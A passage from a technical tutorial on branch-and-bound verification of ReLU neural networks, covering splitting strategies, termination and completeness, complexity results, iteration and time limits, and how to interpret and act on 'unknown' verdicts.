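Unintentionally changing the order in which a verifier searches regions can make it find fewer violations. When Davis and Wu added their lemmas to Marabou, it proved 266 properties on a language benchmark instead of 242, but found 575 violations instead of 596. They attribute the drop to the changed order, which can make the verifier reach a region with a counterexample later.

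### Making several splits at once

Along one path of splits, the lower bound usually rises until it passes zero. An ordinary verifier computes a bound after every split. BMiner, Ren and colleagues' verifier, splits several ReLUs at once and skips the bounds in between.

Its simpler version computes bounds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on further splits until one is positive, then uses binary search to find the first split at which the property holds. Suppose that happens after three splits, with ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 all on. The verifier still has to cover the rest of the region, so it adds three parts to the queue:

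- ReLU 1 off
- ReLU 1 on and ReLU 2 off
- ReLUs 1 and 2 on and ReLU 3 off

Every unnecessary split would add another part to this list, so BMiner searches for the first successful depth instead of jumping as far as it can.

The other version estimates the split at which the bound will reach zero by extending a straight line through two known bounds. If the original region's bound is L0 and the bound after t splits is L, the estimate is t·L0/(L0 − L). For example, if the bound is −2 at the start and −1.2 after four splits, this version computes the bound at the tenth split next and uses it to correct the estimate. In one problem, on lines of 16 to 40 splits, it had to compute 6.3 bounds on average, compared with 11.2 for the simpler version.

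Both versions rely on the bound rising steadily, which α-β-CROWN's bounds don't guarantee. Ren and colleagues found that at least 97% of the lines of splits had no fall in the bound on four of their five networks, and 72% had none on the fifth. A fall can waste time but can't make a proof wrong, since the verifier still requires a positive bound on every part.

The straight-line version took 17% to 29% less time on average than α-β-CROWN, depending on the network, and proved 373 properties to α-β-CROWN's 364. In its worst case it was 16.7% slower, because it jumped too far and had to go back. The simpler version saved only about 4%. Ren and colleagues ran these tests on eight-core machines and left graphics processors for later work, so the savings may differ on hardware that bounds many regions at once.

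### Bounding several regions at once

The regions in the queue don't depend on one another, so a verifier can also process many of them in one batch. On the toy network, if each batch holds a whole level of the tree, y > −5 takes three rounds instead of seven separate bounds, and breadth-first search disproves y > −2.75 in five rounds instead of sixteen. The total arithmetic doesn't fall, and it can rise when the property is false, because a batch may include regions that a one-at-a-time search would not have reached. But a graphics processor can do the work in parallel. In the β-CROWN tests described earlier, moving from one CPU core to a graphics processor made the verifier between 2 and 8 times as fast.

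ReluVal spreads its regions over CPU threads. Some parts of the tree grow much deeper than others, so a few threads can keep running long after the others finish. ReluVal detects the deeper parts during the run and redistributes them among the threads. On an eight-core machine, it proved one property within 4 hours, while Reluplex ran for more than 5 days without an answer.

### Reusing the tree after the network changes

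Developers often adjust a network after verifying it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. IVAN, the incremental verifier of Ugare and colleagues, uses the old search tree to choose better splits for the new network. Starting from the leaves of the old tree already saves work, reducing the number of bounds from nine to five in their example.

IVAN also measures how much each split improved the bound on the old network and adds this to the score its usual rule gives that ReLU. The example again takes five bound computations, with two splits, if the search starts from scratch and uses only the improved rule.

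To combine the two ideas, IVAN removes splits that did little. The first split in the example was poor, so IVAN deletes it, discards everything below one of its two parts, and attaches what lay below the other part directly to the root. The leaves still cover the whole region, because every remaining split divides its region into both cases of a ReLU. The new tree has three leaves, and three bounds prove the property on the changed network.

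On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU splits, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again, and at most 43 times as fast. If the weights have changed so much that an old leaf no longer holds, IVAN splits it further as usual. The old and new networks must have the same architecture because the old splits must refer to ReLUs in the new network.

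## Whether the loop is certain to end

The ten-line loop is always correct when it answers "holds" or "violated", but nothing so far guarantees that it ever returns either answer. Liu and colleagues treat termination as separate from completeness, because a verifier that gives up after a fixed number of steps always terminates, possibly with "unknown". Whether the loop would reach "holds" or "violated" with unlimited time and memory depends mainly on whether the verifier splits ReLUs or input ranges.

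### Splitting until every ReLU is fixed

Suppose N ReLUs are unstable over the input region. Each ReLU split fixes at least one of them, so no unstable ReLU is left after at most N splits along any path. The search tree therefore has at most 2^N leaves and 2^(N+1) − 1 regions. For the toy network, these limits are 4 leaves and 7 regions.

The network is linear in such a leaf, and every split has added one linear condition on the input, so a linear program can find the exact minimum of the margin there. If the conditions have no solution, the leaf contains no inputs and the verifier drops it. If the minimum is above 0, the property holds in the leaf and the verifier drops it. If the minimum is 0 or less, the solver returns an input that reaches it, and that input is a real counterexample because the linear program uses no relaxation. The verifier can therefore decide every such leaf, so the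 loop ends regardless of the order in which it takes the regions.

This guarantee is little help in estimating the running time. The CIFAR-10 network called Base in the earlier comparisons has 3,172 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^3172 cases, a 955-digit number. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on choosing splits with reinforcement learning, calls enumerating every case infeasible. Verifiers finish in practice because they can usually drop a region long before they have fixed all its ReLUs.

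### Splits that contradict each other

The argument above uses a linear program in each leaf, and a faster bound is not always a safe substitute. Earlier work had usually assumed that branch and bound is complete if its bounds are sound and it considers every case. Xu and colleagues disproved this with a network that has one input x, from −1 to 1, and two ReLUs that both receive x:

f = max(x, 0) − max(x, 0).

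The output is always 0, so the property f > −0.5 is true. Splitting both ReLUs gives four leaves:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | f in the leaf | CROWN's lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − x | 0 |
| off | off | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0 − x | −1 |
| on | off | x − 0 | −1 |

When one ReLU is on and the other is off, x must be both at least 0 and at most 0. CROWN doesn't use these conditions and minimises over the range from −1 to 1. Its bound of −1 is too low to prove the property, and no ReLU is left to split, so the verifier can't make progress, even though the property is true. A linear program that includes both conditions allows only x = 0 and proves the property there.

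Contradictory splits are common in networks with few inputs. The 50 ReLUs in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network have 2^50 combinations of cases, about 10^15. But each ReLU changes case along one flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide that space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The other combinations contain no inputs, except perhaps points on the boundaries.

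Xu and colleagues state in a theorem that the verifier is complete if a linear program detects every contradictory leaf. In the proof, they assume that CROWN's bound is exact on the remaining leaves, which isn't true in general. In the earlier example with the property y < 1, CROWN's bound was −3 in a leaf that contains half the square, although the margin there is at least 1. The linear program therefore has to compute the bound as well as check for contradictions. Their program does both, so the gap in the proof doesn't affect the method.

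Linear programs are slow, so Xu and colleagues use them only when CROWN's bounds stop improving or every unstable ReLU has been split. Their pseudocode instead calls the linear program only when the number of undecided regions reaches a threshold, which they set to 12,000. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would never call the linear program on the network above, because only two regions stay undecided.

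β-CROWN's multipliers can also repair the bound. In the leaf where the first ReLU is off and the second is on, adding 1·x for the condition x ≤ 0 changes −x to 0, which is enough. But a fixed number of gradient steps may stop before it reaches good multipliers, so a strict guarantee still needs an exact solution in the leaves.

### Cutting the inputs into small enough boxes

Input splitting can continue indefinitely, because the verifier can always halve a box again. It usually ends anyway, because the bounds become more accurate as the boxes shrink.

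Let w be the length of a box's longest edge. In interval arithmetic, a weighted sum is at most as wide as its widest input multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. Let K be the product of the largest sum of absolute weights in each layer. The computed interval for the margin is then at most K·w wide. In the toy network, the absolute weights sum to 2 for each ReLU's input and for the output, so K = 2·2 = 4.

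Now suppose the property is true and the smallest margin over the whole region is m > 0. The computed interval for any box contains that box's true margins, so its upper end is at least m and its lower end is at least m − K·w. The verifier therefore drops every box narrower than m/K. With d inputs that each have a range of width W, covering the region takes about

(K·W/m)^d

boxes of that size. Halving can make the edges up to half as long as necessary, so a firm upper limit on the number of boxes is (2K·W/m)^d.

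For y > −5, with K = 4, W = 4, m = 1 and d = 2, the formula gives 256 boxes, but the earlier run needed only four. The formula assumes the margin is as low as m in every box and the interval is as wide as K allows. On this network, the interval for y is only 2w wide. In boxes where x1 + x2 changes sign, the lower bound on y is −2w, which is −4 for the quarters. The lower bound is exact in all other boxes.

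With the same ratio, K·W/m = 16, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Problem | Inputs | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| toy network | 2 | 256 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,048,576 |
| handwritten digit | 784 | a number with 945 digits |
| colour photograph | 3,072 | a number with 3,700 digits |

Zhang and colleagues call input splitting intractable for images because of this exponential growth. The ratio is also likely to be much larger in a deep network. If the absolute weights sum to 10 in each of seven layers, K is ten million. But the formula describes a worst case. ReluVal, which splits only inputs, proved 39.4% of 5,000 handwritten digits robust to changes of up to 5 in each pixel value.

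Wang and colleagues, who developed ReluVal, similarly proved that cutting every input range into N equal pieces reduces the total error in the output range to at most 2K·W/N. Their printed formula combines only the N boxes along the region's diagonal, but covering the region takes N^d boxes.

The loop also ends on a false property if the smallest margin is a negative number −v. The box that contains the minimum cannot have a positive lower bound, so the verifier never drops it. Once that box is no wider than v/K, every point in it has a margin of at most 0, so testing the centre gives a counterexample.

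The splitting rule still has to reduce every edge of the box. A rule that only cut x1 would leave the error from x2 in place. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, require this for their verifier to be complete. Their verifier bounds the probability that a random input satisfies a property. They also require that the bounds converge as boxes shrink, which they prove for CROWN, and that the verifier eventually selects every region with non-zero probability. Cutting the longest edge satisfies the splitting condition. They could not give the same guarantee for BaBSB, which tries each cut and compares bounds, although it was the fastest rule in their tests. Cutting the longest edge at every k-th split restores the guarantee at similar speed.

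### When the minimum is exactly at the threshold

The formula for the number of boxes has no finite value when m = 0. On the toy network, this happens for the property y > −4, which is false only at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2).

For every h > 0, a square of side h at the corner (2, 2) has a lower bound on y of exactly −4, so the margin's lower bound is 0 and the verifier can't drop the square. The output at the square's centre is −4 + h, which satisfies the property. In the breadth-first run, all four quarters stay undecided. After the next cuts, six of the eight boxes have a lower bound of −3 on y, and the verifier drops them. Every later level has four boxes, and the verifier drops two and splits the two at the corners, so the run never ends.

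Testing corners would find the counterexample here, but it doesn't always work. For example, on the range from 0 to 1, |x − 1/3| > 0 is false only at x = 1/3. Repeated halving produces only fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, so no corner or centre is ever 1/3.

ReLU splitting decides both cases. For y > −4, the verifier splits on the first ReLU. Where that ReLU is on, y = −(x1 + x2), and the linear program returns the corner (2, 2) with an output of −4. Running the network on that corner confirms the violation. For |x − 1/3|, the linear program returns x = 1/3 in the same way.

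True properties can have the same problem if a margin of 0 counts as satisfying them. Boetius and colleagues use this convention and describe interval arithmetic with bisection and first-in-first-out selection as a complete verifier. But on Xu and colleagues' network with the property f ≥ 0, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of a − b for any box [a, b] with a ≥ 0. This bound is always negative, so the verifier would keep halving boxes although the property is true. In the theorem about their own verifier, Boetius and colleagues exclude cases where the value is exactly at the threshold. Wang and colleagues state that refinement always converges in finitely many steps. This is true for any chosen accuracy, but no finite accuracy is enough to decide a property whose margin is exactly 0.

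### A search that never reaches the counterexample

Depth-first search can run forever even when the smallest margin is well below 0. Take y > −2.75 with the usual cuts and centre tests, and suppose the verifier always enters the left part before the right and the upper part before the lower. The 17th region it takes is [−2, −1.75] × [−0.75, −0.5], which touches the threshold only at its corner (−2, −0.75). The next undecided regions all contain that corner:

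| Region | Lower bound on y | Output at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1.75] × [−0.75, −0.5] | −2.75 | −2.5 |
| [−2, −1.875] × [−0.75, −0.5] | −2.75 | −2.5625 |
| [−2, −1.875] × [−0.75, −0.625] | −2.75 | −2.625 |
| [−2, −1.9375] × [−0.75, −0.625] | −2.75 | −2.65625 |

The outputs at the centres approach −2.75 but never reach it, so the verifier never leaves this corner. It therefore never checks the box directly below the first one, [−2, −1.75] × [−1, −0.75], whose centre is a counterexample.

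Many other boxes can keep a search running forever in this way, such as [−1.5, −1.25] × [−1.25, −1], where only the corner (−1.5, −1.25) reaches the threshold. A verifier that tests centres never examines this box, because it first finds a counterexample at the centre of the larger box [−2, −1] × [−2, −1]. But a depth-first verifier that returns "violated" only when every output in a box breaks the property can keep splitting the smaller box forever.

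Breadth-first search avoids the trap because it finishes all the boxes of one size before it takes smaller ones. When it takes the upper part first, as here, it finds a counterexample in the 21st region. Taking the region with the lowest bound first also works in this example, since the boxes that trap depth-first search have a margin bound of 0 and the box containing the counterexample has a bound of −0.25. With ReLU splitting, the search tree is finite, so depth-first search always gets back to the other regions.

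### Stopping with a tolerance

A small tolerance ε can force input splitting to end, but it changes what the answer means. The table shows the results of three rules that use a tolerance, each applied to the false property y > −4 with ε = 0.01.

| Rule | Meaning of "holds" | Meaning of "violated" | Answer for y > −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| return "violated" if a tested margin is at most ε | the property is true | some margin is at most ε | violated |
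| drop a region if its bound is above −ε | every margin is above −ε | the property is false | holds |
| return "unknown" once the bounds on the minimum differ by at most ε | the property is true | the property is false | unknown |

With the first rule, the verifier stops at a corner square of side 1/128. The output at its centre is about −3.992, which satisfies the original property, so the centre is not a counterexample, although the answer "violated" is correct here. The same rule can also return "violated" for a true property whose smallest margin is between 0 and ε. The loop always ends under this rule, because once K·w is below ε, any box whose centre has a margin above ε has a lower bound above 0.

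The second rule drops all four quarters and returns "holds", which is wrong for the property as written. It is safe only if margins slightly below 0 are acceptable. With this rule, the loop ends for a similar reason. In a small enough box, a positive margin at the centre guarantees a lower bound above −ε.

Bunel and colleagues use the third stopping condition to find a minimum, but their algorithm then returns the upper bound instead of "unknown". For y > −4, the algorithm stops with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1/128 on the smallest margin. The returned number is positive, so reading its sign would give a false "holds".

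Boetius and colleagues suggest avoiding ties by making the property slightly stricter. If the verifier proves the stricter property, the original also holds. But this can create a new tie. For example, interval arithmetic proves y > −4.01 on the four quarters. Tightening that property by 0.01 gives y > −4, and input splitting with centre tests never ends on it.

### How long the worst case can take

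For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide every case, including ties, without branch and bound. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves this by translating the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, which allows addition, multiplication by constants, comparisons and logical operators. A ReLU with input z and output r becomes "z ≤ 0 and r = 0, or z > 0 and r = z". The algorithm then builds an automaton that reads the binary digits of the variables, and checks whether the automaton accepts any sequence of digits. The method also covers properties that compare two networks, such as whether they always choose the same label.

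The loop may still be slow, because Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Here, the problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists. One way to show that it is in NP is to guess the case of every ReLU and solve a single linear program. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives an argument of this kind, which shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and not from the input values.

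The proof that the problem is hard turns a logical formula into a network. A clause such as "a or b or c" can become the condition a + b + c ≥ 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. But the inputs are real numbers, so setting all three to 1/3 also satisfies the condition. The network therefore needs another part that forces each input to 0 or 1. That part can compute x − max(2x − 1, 0), for instance, which is 0 at both values and positive in between. The 2021 paper found flaws in the original proofs but did not dispute the result. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repaired the step that turns real inputs into true-or-false values.

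Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no complete verifier can solve every problem in polynomial time. A counterexample is short and quick to check, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long. Better splitting rules and faster hardware can make many problems easy, but they don't change this worst case. On the Deep network from the earlier comparison, which has 3,756 ReLUs, β-CROWN needed only 205 branches on average.

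Limiting only a network's depth or only its width doesn't remove the difficulty. The 2021 paper proves that networks with a single layer are hard to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks that are only four neurons wide, with four inputs. In its proof, blocks of layers carry out successive steps of a simulated computer program, so the network can be very deep. The number of boxes given by the formula (K·W/m)^d can still grow exponentially with depth, even though d is only 4, because K can double with every layer.

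*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) reports that some restricted combinations of networks and properties have fast algorithms. It also reports that verification is harder in theory for networks with quantised arithmetic, which stores numbers in a few bits. If the property can refer to individual bits, verification is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

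### Smooth activation functions

Neuron splits don't make a verifier complete for the sigmoid or tanh, but input splitting works much as before. Both functions have a slope of at most 1 everywhere, so they never widen an interval, and the argument with K still applies. The loop therefore reaches the right answer if the smallest margin is not exactly 0, the splitting rule shrinks every edge and the search is breadth-first.

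It is much harder to say whether any algorithm can also decide the exact ties. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that was guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on every network with smooth activations. They proved that finding one for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is equivalent to solving Tarski's exponential function problem, which had been open since the 1950s. That problem is whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function.

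One direction of their proof rewrites the network. The equation r = sigmoid(z) is the same as (e^z + 1)·r = e^z, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify these networks. In the other direction, the activation functions have to express everything in Tarski's problem. NLReLU(x) is ln(max(x, 0) + 1), and for x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

A network query can also express multiplication if it can use logarithms, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). This direction requires the NLReLU activation, which few networks use. Verification might therefore be decidable for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, even if Tarski's problem is not.

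*Verisig* (2018), a paper that introduced a method for verifying systems controlled by neural networks, proves that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids, under mild assumptions. For deeper sigmoid networks, it shows that the problem is decidable if every constraint may be off by a small δ. Isac and colleagues cite a related result that computing the range of a network's output to within an error of ε is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

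## Iteration limits, timeouts and what to do with an unknown

A loop that is guaranteed to end may still need more time or memory than is available, so practical verifiers stop at a limit and return "unknown". By then, the run has usually proved the property on part of the region, and the user can get some idea of what to try next from its log.

### Counting iterations

The breadth-first search in ModelVerification.jl has two settings, which Intelligent Control Lab documents in *Branching*. `batch_size` is the number of regions the program takes from the queue at once, and `max_iter` is the number of times it may do so. A run therefore examines at most `max_iter` × `batch_size` regions, and usually fewer, because the first batches aren't full.

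The earlier proof of y > −5 with interval arithmetic examined seven regions, so it takes seven iterations at batch size 1. At batch size 4 it takes three, one for each level of the tree. The splitting method `Bisect` has a setting, `num_split`, that lets it cut a region several times before computing new bounds. If the program makes both cuts at once, it goes straight from the square to the quarters and needs five iterations at batch size 1.

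With a batch size of 1 and a limit of six iterations, the program drops three quarters and stops with the fourth still in the queue. It returns "unknown", although computing one more bound would have completed the proof.

A proof with s two-way splits requires processing 2s + 1 regions, so an iteration limit of N at batch size 1 allows at most (N − 1)/2 splits. The code example in Wei and colleagues' paper sets `max_iter` to 10, which is enough for four splits. An "unknown" under such a low limit is weak evidence that a problem is hard.

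The same iteration limit can also allow different amounts of work in different tools. ReluVal in the SISL library has a `max_iter` parameter too, according to the NeuralVerification documentation, but each iteration after the first splits one region and bounds both halves. The toy proof has three splits, so it needs four iterations in ReluVal instead of seven.

After its last permitted iteration, a program with an iteration limit has to check once more whether the queue is empty. Intelligent Control Lab's *Flow* describes `search_branches` as making this check, so a limit of seven is enough for the toy run. A program that checked only at the start of each iteration would need a limit of eight, because with seven it would drop the last quarter and then return "unknown".

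That mistake only loses a verdict. A much worse one is to add the limit to line 2 of the ten-line loop, so that it reads "while the queue is not empty and the limit is not reached". On reaching the limit, the program would then return "holds" on line 10 with regions still undecided. If the tool uses plain interval arithmetic, the toy run is a quick test for both mistakes. A limit of six should give "unknown" and a limit of seven should give "holds".

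### Limits on time, memory and depth

The `verify` function in ModelVerification.jl returns `:timeout` when it reaches its time limit, which is 86,400 seconds (24 hours) by default. A script that reads the results should treat `:timeout` and `:unknown` the same way. It should also accept two names for a proof, because *Flow* uses `:verified` in one place and `:holds` in others.

A verifier that checks the clock only between batches can overrun its time limit by up to the length of one batch. An outside process can kill the verifier on time, but this loses any partial results the verifier hasn't written to disk.

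A verifier can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. Suppose the search drops no regions in the first 20 levels of the tree. Breadth-first search then has 1,048,576 regions waiting, while depth-first search has about 20. If the program stores l and u as 32-bit numbers for each of the Base network's 3,172 ReLUs in every region, the breadth-first queue takes about 27 gigabytes, which is more than the 24 gigabytes on the graphics cards that most entrants used in the 2026 competition.

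Reducing the batch size lowers the memory needed for each bounding step, but it requires more iterations and doesn't shrink the queue. ModelVerification.jl also has a `pre_split` option that cuts the input region before computing any bound, for input sets so large that the first bound could exhaust the memory.

A depth limit stops the program from splitting a region that is already a set number of splits deep, so depth-first search can't keep splitting the same small part of the input space forever. The program has to keep any region that reaches the limit on a list of undecided ones, because dropping it could produce a false "holds". In the earlier example with y > −2.75, the search got stuck at its 17th region, which is eight splits deep. With a depth limit of eight, it would set that region aside, move to the box directly below it and find a counterexample at that box's centre.

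### What an unfinished run has proved

The toy run that stopped after six iterations has these partial results:

| Partial result | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| certified share | 75% of the area | the property holds on three quarters of the square |
| lowest remaining bound on the margin | −1 | y ≥ −6 on the whole square |
| best test point | margin 4, at (−1, 0) | the smallest margin is at most 4 |

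The last quarter has not been bounded yet, but it lies inside a half whose margin bound is −1, and that bound is valid for every part of the half. The dropped quarters all have higher bounds, so the run has proved a weaker property, such as y > −6.1, on the whole square. This may be enough for an application.

The user can also pass the remaining regions to a different method. CROWN proves the last quarter immediately. The property then holds on the whole square, because each piece has a proof from a sound method. If the remaining regions are boxes, the user can write each one as a separate query for another tool. The edges have to match exactly so that there are no gaps between the parts.

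ModelVerification.jl can report the certified share (`comp_verified_ratio`) and the bounds it has verified (`collect_bound`). It calculates the share only for input splits, where each part is a known fraction of the box. After ReLU splits, the parts are no longer boxes, and their volumes are hard to compute. Wei and colleagues also list enumerating all safe or unsafe regions as a feature of the toolbox, which would help someone repair a network in those regions, but *Flow* still marks the corresponding result type as "to-be-supported".

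Another option is to look for a smaller region on which the verifier finishes. If `search_adv_bound` is on, the toolbox calls `search_adv_input_bound` after an "unknown" or "violated" result. This function scales down the input region and uses binary search to find the largest version that still returns `:holds`, to within 0.001 by default. On the toy network with a limit of six iterations, it should find a square from about −1.66 to 1.66. At that size, the bounds on the two halves are high enough for the proof to take three iterations.

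A search like this takes about ten verification runs to reach a precision of 0.001, so it can be slow when each run is close to its time limit. The result also depends on the settings. The property holds on the full square, but the search stops at 1.66 only because of the limit. The region it returns is safe, but a larger one may be safe too.

### A certified share is not a probability of safety

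A property can be false even when a verifier has certified 99.8% of the input area, so that percentage is not the probability that the property holds. For example, y > −3.9 is false, but the breadth-first run with centre tests could stop just after finishing the boxes of side 1/8, before it has tested a counterexample. By then it has certified the whole square except one box at each of two corners, which together make up 1/512 of the area.

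The certified share measures volume, not the probability that a future input is safe, because real inputs aren't spread evenly over a box. If an aircraft system spends most of its time in the uncertified part, a high share gives little assurance that it is safe.

With many inputs, the certified share of the volume can also mislead. If a verifier proves the property for the photograph at 99% of the intended ε, the certified box has only 0.99^3072 of the original volume, which is about 4 parts in 100 trillion. For images, the largest ε that the verifier can prove is far more useful than the certified share.

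### Finding out why the run failed

The label is the first thing to check. An error may only mean that the tool doesn't support one of the network's layers, and a memory failure may disappear with a smaller batch. If the verifier simply ran out of time or iterations, compare how two numbers changed during the run: the lowest bound among the undecided regions, and the lowest margin at any tested point. For y > −3.9 on the toy network, they change like this:

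| Size of the regions | Lowest bound on the margin | Lowest tested margin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | −4.1 | 3.9 |
| 2 × 4 | −2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 × 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 × 2 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 × 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| ½ × 1 | −0.1 | 0.65 |

The bound stops rising at −0.1, the exact minimum, so more splitting or tightening cannot raise it. The margins at the tested points are still falling towards that value, so the right response is to search longer for a counterexample. Testing the corner (2, 2) would end the run at once.

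A flat bound can also occur when the property holds and more tests would be useless. In the earlier network whose two ReLUs cancel, the output is always 0, so every test of f > −0.5 gives a margin of 0.5, but CROWN's margin bound stays at −0.5 in the contradictory regions. The verifier then needs a bound that takes the split conditions into account.

The following rules of thumb extend these two cases. They suggest what to try first and don't prove anything about the property.

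| Lowest bound | Lowest tested margin | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| rising steadily | well above 0 | continue with a higher limit |
| flat | falling, or close to 0 | a longer gradient search from the best point |
| flat | flat and well above 0 | a tighter bound, or a different kind of split |
| barely negative | well above 0 | more optimisation steps, cuts, or an exact solver on the remaining regions |
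| far below 0 with little progress | well above 0 | a smaller region, or retraining |

If both numbers approach 0, the minimum may be exactly at the threshold, in which case ReLU splitting with an exact solver is a better choice than input splitting.

A rising bound doesn't guarantee that the run will finish soon. The program splits each region it can't drop into two new ones, so the queue shrinks only if the program drops more than half of the regions it takes out. If it drops a constant share p, it has to compute an average of 1/(2p − 1) bounds for each waiting region, which is 5 at 60% and 50 at 51%. The share usually rises as the regions get smaller, so this estimate is often too high early in a run.

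With input splitting, the running time also depends on the number of inputs. Halving the error in the bound can require halving every edge of each region, which multiplies the number of regions by up to 32 for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. If a run takes an hour to reduce the error to twice the required level, finishing may therefore take another day or more.

When a verifier runs out of time, a better splitting rule can help more than a longer time limit, as Davis and colleagues found with lookahead on the hard NN4Sys instance.

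### Trying another verifier

A second tool may succeed where the first failed. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image networks, with 100 images for each network. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. The table covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 problems per dataset.

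| Verifiers | Dataset | At least one solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| five on CPUs | MNIST | 1,913 | 42 |
| three on GPUs | MNIST | 2,308 | 948 |
| five on CPUs | CIFAR-10 | 972 | 0 |
| three on GPUs | CIFAR-10 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak verifier can lower the last column, so the gap overstates how much a second tool would add. But König found that the strongest verifiers also complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, and each solved many instances that the other didn't. After an "unknown", a tool that uses a different method is probably a better choice than one that uses a similar method.

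### Shrinking the region or retraining the network

Shrinking the region gives a proof of a weaker property, so anyone who does this should report the new region with the answer. Retraining keeps the original property but changes the network. Certified training includes a computed bound in the training objective so that the finished network is easier to verify.

Even these networks produce many unknowns. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark built from six such networks. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α-β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. These are the results for the four CIFAR-10 networks:

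| Network | ε | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The networks for the larger ε have few timeouts, but they misclassify over 40% of the photographs. Retraining a network to make it easier to verify can therefore greatly reduce its accuracy.

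The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. Because any undecided image could be robust, the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for CNN-7 and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide version. Comparing only the proved shares would make the wide network look clearly worse, but part of the difference may be due to how hard that network is to verify.

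It is useful to publish the number of unknowns alongside the counts of "holds" and "violated". Wei and colleagues do this for a test on 100 photographs, each partly covered by a black block of 6 by 6 pixels. The verifier returned 54 "holds", 46 "violated" and no unknowns for one residual network, and 72, 28 and none for a deeper one. Because there were no unknowns, 54% and 72% are the exact shares of these images for which the property holds.

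### Stopping hopeless runs early

Each timeout uses the entire time limit without producing a verdict. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained a program to predict timeouts during the run.

Their predictor uses two groups of measurements. Some describe the problem before the first split:

- the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image
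- the bounds from the first, incomplete attempt at a proof
- the margin that the first search for a counterexample reached
- the number of unstable ReLUs.

Some quantities change during the run, such as the current bounds, the depth of the tree, the number of regions, the share already proved and the time taken by the last batch.

Every 10 seconds, a random forest (200 decision trees that vote) estimates whether the run will still be undecided at the 600-second limit. Each checkpoint has its own forest, trained on earlier runs from the same benchmark. If the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeds 99%, the program stops the run and returns "unknown". Stopping early can't produce a wrong verdict, though it can lose one that the run would have reached before the limit. Users who care more about saving time can lower the threshold.

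Kaulen and colleagues recorded complete runs of three verifiers, α-β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to eleven image benchmarks, and then simulated the early stops on the recordings. Stopping early reduced running time by 64% on average. Among runs that lasted past the first checkpoint, the predictor identified 84% of the timeouts on average and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

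Across the benchmarks, α-β-CROWN's total time fell from about 326 to 71 GPU hours, with 17 of 5,785 verdicts lost. The savings varied a lot between benchmarks. On the Marabou benchmark, where most runs time out, Kaulen and colleagues cut α-β-CROWN's time by 95% and lost one verdict of 193. On Conv Small, where α-β-CROWN solves almost everything, they cut the time by 20% and lost ten verdicts, more than on any other benchmark. The recordings for Conv Small contain very few timeouts to learn from.

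The 64% doesn't include the full-length runs that supplied the training data, so the method makes most sense for someone with thousands of similar problems on one network. For a single "unknown", the same measurements are still worth reading by eye.

### Time limits and scores in the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, whoever proposed a benchmark also set the time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark could add up to at most six hours. That allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks and adjusted the limits to account for it. Start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. There was no bonus for speed, so a tool could use all of its time without losing points.

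When a correct verdict scores 10 points, an "unknown" scores none and a wrong verdict loses 150, a tool should answer "unknown" unless its verdict has a better than 93.75% chance of being right. At that probability, the expected gain equals the expected loss (10 × 0.9375 = 150 × 0.0625). On safeNLP, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct verdicts and 86 wrong ones, for a total of −3,270 points. It would have scored 9,630 if it had answered "unknown" on those 86. On SoundnessBench, α-β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and got the other wrong, so it scored 440 points, less than the 530 for Vibecheck, which solved 53 and left seven undecided.

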